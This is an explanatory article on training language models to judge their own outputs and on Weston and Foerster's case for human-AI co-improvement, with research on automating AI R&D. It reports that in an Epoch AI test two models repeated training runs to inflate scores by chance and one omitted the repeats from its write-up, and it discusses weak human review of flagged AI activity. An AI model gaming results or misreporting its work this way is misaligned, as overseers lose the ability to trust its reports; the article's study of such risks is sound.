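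To counter position bias, the team trained J1 on every pair of answers in both orders. They also tried a stricter reward on an 8-billion-parameter version, given only when the model judged a pair correctly in both orders. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs, the share it got right in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%. Scoring each answer separately worked better still, at 57.7%, because order then can't affect the verdict. The 70-billion-parameter J1, trained on both orders without the stricter reward, still changed its verdict with the order on about a fifth of JudgeBench pairs.

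The table compares that larger J1 with the Llama model it started from and with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. All figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, and the last two rows count a pair only if the judge was right in both orders. PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama-3.3-70B | J1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
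| PPE Preference | Agreement with human preferences | 65.9 | 66.3 | **68.0** |
| PPE Correctness | Telling right answers from wrong | 65.7 | 72.9 | **76.5** |
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 85.4 | **93.3** | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors and misleading style | 69.5 | 82.7 | **88.6** |
| JudgeBench | Hard knowledge, maths and coding pairs | 48.6 | 60.0 | **68.9** |
| FollowBenchEval | Keeping to detailed instructions | 52.2 | 69.3 | **71.7** |

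Judges trained on constructed pairs became much better at finding mistakes but hardly better at predicting which answers people like. J1's agreement with people on PPE Preference rose by just 0.4 points, and the Self-Taught Evaluator's agreement with people on MT-Bench also barely changed. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude from two categories of RewardBench that J1 is a better judge of subjective prompts than R1, but R1 agreed with people more often on PPE Preference. RewardBench is the only benchmark on which J1 beats R1, and the team also used it to choose among versions of J1.

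When problems have known answers, training can work without a judge. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) has a model write solutions to school mathematics problems, pairs solutions that reach the known answer with ones that don't, and trains the model on these pairs, repeating the process over several rounds. The training uses DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. Self-consistency training replaces the known answer with the model's own majority answer, so it risks the collapse described earlier.

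### A stronger judge during pretraining

Most text has no answer key to check a model's output against, so Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model instead in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, first posted in January 2026 as *Self-Improving Pretraining*. Pretraining, a language model's first stage of training, normally teaches it to reproduce whatever comes next in a document, including insults and false claims, and developers try to correct this afterwards.

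Tan and colleagues split documents into an opening and a 128-token continuation. A candidate continuation can be the original text, a stronger model's rewrite of it, or an attempt by the model in training. For safety, the team trained the rewriter to copy harmless text exactly and to replace unsafe text with something safe. A fixed judge scores the candidates, and the model trains with DPO on the best and worst, with new pairs made during training. Early on, the model writes poor continuations, so the judge usually scores the original or the rewrite highest. As the model improves, its own attempts score highest more often.

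The main experiments began with a Llama model of 1.4 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary pretraining. They used the judge but no rewrites, and the model wrote 16 continuations each time. Factuality and safety had separate runs:

| | Starting model | More ordinary pretraining | With the judge | Relative gain over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 36.2% |
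| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 | 18.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, scored most of the tests. It was also the training judge in the factuality run, so part of the factuality gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. Two of the five factuality tests are multiple-choice with fixed answers, so they avoid this problem. Scores on those two rose from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. The model became more factual, but by less than the average gain of 15.3 points suggests.

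The safety result was judged more independently, because a smaller Llama model, fine-tuned for the purpose, was the judge in training and GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in the tests. The trained model did worse than its average on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a safety benchmark, where its continuations were safe only 49.0% of the time, up from 39.5%.

Safety scores alone can also mislead. When the team trained the model on its own continuations with no judge, it scored 99.5% for safety because it had begun to write meaningless strings of words and symbols. The training judges therefore scored quality as well. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so a judge that reads training text for safety may miss some harmful data.

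The judge in this method is a separate, stronger model that stays fixed. The model in training does none of the scoring, so despite its name, the method is not self-rewarding in the 2024 sense. Because the better judgment comes from another model, the method can't show whether a model could have judged as well on its own.

### Teaching a model to review its answers

Later in the paper, the model again judges its own work. After each answer, it writes a short critique that ends in a verdict, which Tan and colleagues call post-thinking. In the safety experiment, the 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a stronger judge's critiques of its text while also training on that judge's scores. Its ordinary continuations scored 94.6% for safety, compared with 91.1% for the earlier method. When it wrote eight continuations and kept the one its own critiques rated safest, the score rose to 98.2%.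 GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.4% when choosing from eight in the same way, but it also decided which continuations counted as safe.

At first, the self-judge labelled nearly everything safe, a failure similar to the meta-judge's drift towards high scores. As the model became safer, more and more of the critiques it learned to imitate ended in "Safe". On a test set in which half the examples were unsafe, it flagged fewer than 10% of all examples. The team then trained it only on critiques of pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation, and it reached about 86% accuracy.

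In mathematics, the researchers could remove the teacher. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned from a stronger model to write out its reasoning, and first trained it to imitate critiques, as before. In the last stage, a program compared each solution with the known answer, and the model earned a point when its own judgment of the solution matched the program's result. At test time, the model judged solutions without the program or the known answers.

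To test whether the model's verdicts were useful, the team had it solve each problem eight times. They compared a plain majority vote with one that gave more weight to solutions the model had judged correct. When the model had only learned to imitate a teacher's critiques, weighting the votes helped on two of five benchmarks. After the model was trained against the answer key, weighting helped on all five, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. The model also solved more problems than one given ordinary reinforcement learning, but it had gone through extra stages of training, so the difference can't be attributed to learning to judge.

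The self-judge caught 80.6% of wrong solutions on a set of olympiad problems. On the much easier GSM8K it caught only 45.3%, because it accepted nearly everything. Its critiques were most reliable when they tested the answer, for example by substituting a proposed solution back into the equation. When a critique worked through the problem again, it could repeat the same reasoning and make the same mistake. Something similar happened in Chain-of-Verification when the model could see its draft. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside its training, the self-judge's verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

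A last experiment replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had to state its confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, that its solution was right, and earned

$$R = 1 - (c - r)^2,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right about 60% of the time on a certain kind of problem. If it always claims full confidence, it earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, an average of 0.60. If it claims 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and 0.64 when wrong, an average of 0.76. No other claim has a higher average, so the reward favours a model that knows how often it is right.

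Tan and colleagues measured how often a correct solution received more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 67% for the untrained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics made the model better at solving problems but lowered the rate to 61%, while adding the confidence reward raised it to 84%. If the model declined to answer whenever its confidence fell below 0.5, 82.8% of the answers it did give were right, compared with 78.6% for the model with ordinary training. The improvement also transferred to the science questions, where the figure rose from 60% to 76%, although the model was trained only on mathematics. The Llama model's verdicts had shown no such transfer. The two experiments used different models and different rewards, so it isn't clear which explains the different results.

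## Does Weston want AI to improve itself without people?

Weston expects that AI will be able to improve every part of itself, but he wants people to be involved at each step along the way and to keep making decisions afterwards. Readers of his best-known papers could easily assume otherwise, because in them he looked for ways to train models with less human feedback.

In the 2024 paper on self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues argued that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. If human judgments supply the training signal, a model gets no extra reward for an answer that is better than people can recognise. Self-judging therefore looked most promising for answers that people can no longer judge. This argument concerns only who scores a model's answers, and leaves open who should choose the research problems and who should decide whether a model is safe to use.

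### Three statements in eight days

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, dated 5 December 2025, Weston and Foerster called autonomous self-improvement neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. Two days later, Weston gave a short keynote, *Self-challenging agents can improve their own reasoning*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In a talk on the self-improvement of language models on 12 December, he argued that fully intelligent systems will be able to improve all aspects of their makeup, according to Columbia University's abstract. His examples were self-created training data, self-rewarding and meta-rewarding.

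Weston and Foerster still argue for co-improvement in a revised version of the paper, which cites web pages they consulted on 14 December, so Weston had not changed his mind within a week. His views mostly fit together, because in the talk he predicts what AI will be able to do and in the paper he recommends a way of getting there. He and Foerster also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They want people involved throughout to influence what kind of system it becomes.

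Weston and Foerster want people always to remain a necessary part of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with their expectation that AI will eventually surpass people on every measure by a large margin. Once AI is better at everything, people can't be necessary because of their skill. They would be necessary only if a rule barred AI from acting without them, and Weston and Foerster don't discuss who would make or enforce it.

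### What counts as self-improvement

Researchers use "self-improvement" to mean very different things, and Weston and Foerster sort these by which parts of itself a system can change. They define the objective as whatever the training process rewards.

| Kind of self-improvement | What the system can change | Open problems they list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights | Needs much data and computing power; copes poorly with unfamiliar inputs |
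| Training on its own answers | Weights, data | Reward hacking; drift away from human reasoning; computing cost |
| Setting its own tasks | Weights, data | Quality and variety of the tasks |
| Self-rewarding | Weights, data, objective | Value alignment; reliability of its own judgments |
| Rewriting its own design | Weights, objective, architecture, code | Safety, correctness and efficiency; changes people can't interpret |
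| Recursive self-improvement | All of these | Still theoretical; safety |

Self-rewarding falls well short of the last row, since people still design the network and write the code. The problems listed beside it appeared in the experiments, especially with the meta-judge, which came to prefer the higher score almost every time. Nearly two years after he helped introduce self-rewarding, Weston still considered the reliability of a model's judgments unsolved, even though LLM-as-a-judge had become a standard part of building leading models.

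Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already used the term more loosely in a July 2025 letter, quoted in The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. He wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and called the improvement slow but undeniable and superintelligence "now in sight". These remarks could describe almost any row of the table. Five months later, Weston and Foerster, both Meta researchers, cited the letter as a related position on human-centred AI, and it does promise to empower people. But Zuckerberg reported self-improvement as progress, while they called the goal of autonomous self-improvement misguided.

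### The argument for co-improvement

Weston and Foerster point out that past breakthroughs often paired new data with a new method. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, came before AlexNet, the neural network that learned from it so well. Human preference data and RLHF were a similar pair. Researchers found each combination only after a lot of work and many dead ends. Because people and AI currently excel at different things, Weston and Foerster expect them to find the next breakthrough sooner together than either would alone.

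In response to the objection that researchers already use AI, Weston and Foerster argue that models became good at coding because developers put great effort into it, and that nobody has put comparable effort into research collaboration. They propose benchmarks for how well AI works with researchers on tasks such as choosing a problem, designing experiments and analysing errors, then training data and methods that raise the scores. They contrast this with systems that automate research from start to finish and, in their view, mainly speed up the production of papers. One of their two examples is *The AI Scientist*, which Foerster co-wrote in 2024.

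Their main safety argument is that people who take part at every stage have more chances to change course. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need. Under co-improvement, people and AI would jointly develop safety methods, values and constitutions (written principles for a model's behaviour), and test them as they would any other research. The two men also hope for AI that is superhuman at machine-learning theory and could help make systems provably safe.

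They also want labs to publish reproducible results, so that others can check and build on them. They would still let labs withhold some findings to prevent harm, an approach they call managed openness, but they warn against using the risk of misuse as an excuse to protect a company's competitive position. Zuckerberg's letter likewise said that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a company is keeping a model closed to prevent harm or to protect its competitive position.

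### Would working with people be faster?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the goal sensible but doubted that it would happen. In issue 437 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he called the paper aspirational and earnest, and a Rorschach test for the psychology of some AI researchers. It reminded him of a scene in the television series *The Wire* in which a rising criminal tells a security guard trying to uphold the law, "You want it to be one way, but it's the other way". In Clark's reading, researchers who see automated AI research coming are describing how much saner it would be to develop AI cooperatively. He asked whether they were grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist and presenting their anxiety as a position, and answered "Perhaps".

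Clark gives little argument for his forecast, but he has found the weak point in the case for co-improvement. Companies will adopt co-improvement out of self-interest if it really is faster. But if it is slower, a company that insists on it will fall behind one that doesn't, and the safety case will have to rest on something other than competition.

Some of the opponents whom Weston and Foerster quote acknowledge the safety problem. In their essay on an "era of experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI to learn mainly from its own actions and to design and run experiments by itself. They concede that this gives people fewer opportunities to intervene and so requires a high bar of trust. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of research on self-improving systems, expects AI to colonise the galaxy with little role for humans, and thinks people should be proud to have been part of the process.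 He disagrees with Weston and Foerster about what future is worth wanting, so evidence about research speed can't settle their dispute.

For now, AI seems to need people for at least some research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time (time on the chips used to train AI) to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training and leaving out gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

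The models' reports were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. A researcher would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of automation. Owen and Bye still describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. They compared AI with a single human paper and didn't test people and AI working together, so their results support the claim that AI can't yet do this alone, but not that collaboration is the quickest alternative.

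The repeated runs also count against a claim about safety in the co-improvement paper. Weston and Foerster argue that some harms come from too little capability. Their example is jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. They think it works because the model does not "understand" what is happening, and that may well be true of some jailbreaks. But the transcripts from Epoch AI's test show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway, so better understanding alone would not have prevented the reruns.

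METR, an independent evaluator, studied research in which people and AI already work together. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

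The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the finding supports the first half of Weston and Foerster's argument, because Anthropic's researchers were using AI to do AI research and progress sped up. It offers less support for the second half, because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), and the same trend could continue as people do less of the work.

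### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments outside AI research only partly support the idea that people and AI have complementary skills. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

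Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is close to what Weston and Foerster have in mind. This is a correlation, and results varied greatly between experiments. Still, the averages suggest that adding a person to a stronger AI can make the result worse, so collaboration needs careful design even when both sides have something to offer.

Weston's group tested the idea in October 2026. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), with Weston as a joint last author, had an AI agent build benchmarks for other research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, saw how well AI solvers did on them, and revised the tasks over ten rounds. Some runs had no human direction, while in others a person gave either a one-sentence aim or detailed instructions with a selected set of sources.

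In one of the benchmarks, Rebuttal Bench, an AI judges whether authors' replies resolve the weaknesses that reviewers found. Another, Graveyard Bench, tests whether an AI avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. The scores below are from Claude Opus 5, which was not used to build the tasks. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
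|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 84.4 |

Detailed direction helped on both, but by only about six points on Graveyard Bench. The run without direction was done once and produced a different benchmark, so its score of 98.0 is only roughly comparable. The detailed instructions also came with the selected sources, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the instructions themselves.

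A third benchmark, on finding bugs that silently spoil a training run, allows a cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues let the agent work for five rounds, then continued its work in two separate branches, only one of which received further expert guidance. That branch ended with the harder benchmark.

A low score can mean that a task is hard or that it is broken, so AI judges checked the quality of each benchmark. The same model, Muse Spark 1.1, built the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality. Testing other models, such as Claude Opus 5, could reveal tasks that were hard only for particular models, but it could not show that Muse Spark's judgments of quality were right.

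Li and colleagues write that making AI better at doing research with people will only strengthen the advantage of working together. Yet they expect the value of human direction in their experiment to change as models become more powerful. If that value shrinks, their results apply only to one stage of AI development and can't support the hope that people will always be necessary.

### Can people steer research they no longer understand?

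People who take part in the work can influence it only if they can follow it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand records, so people read about one in a million, or fewer. OpenAI has warned that people could become unable to oversee research processes they no longer understand.

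Weston and Foerster answer that co-improvement works in both directions, with AI adding to what people know and can do. That could help, though it is the least detailed part of their proposal. They call for benchmarks of how well AI collaborates, but don't say how to measure whether the researchers understand more afterwards.

Companies also have a growing incentive to leave people out. If AI takes over a share $p$ of a project and does it $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

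$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80% of it ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days, while the part people do still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days. If AI takes over half of the people's part, also doing it ten times faster, the total falls to 19 days. People now do only a tenth of the work, but it takes 10 of those 19 days. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude's working sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

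Better AI research partners are also likely to speed up autonomous AI, because many of the skills are the same. An AI that can suggest a good experiment to a human colleague can also suggest one to another AI. Li and colleagues trained agents to work with people by using AI simulations of people, so agents can practice even collaboration without human partners. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. People there and at other leading companies still set the broad direction and decide whether to release a model, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start handing those decisions to AI soon.
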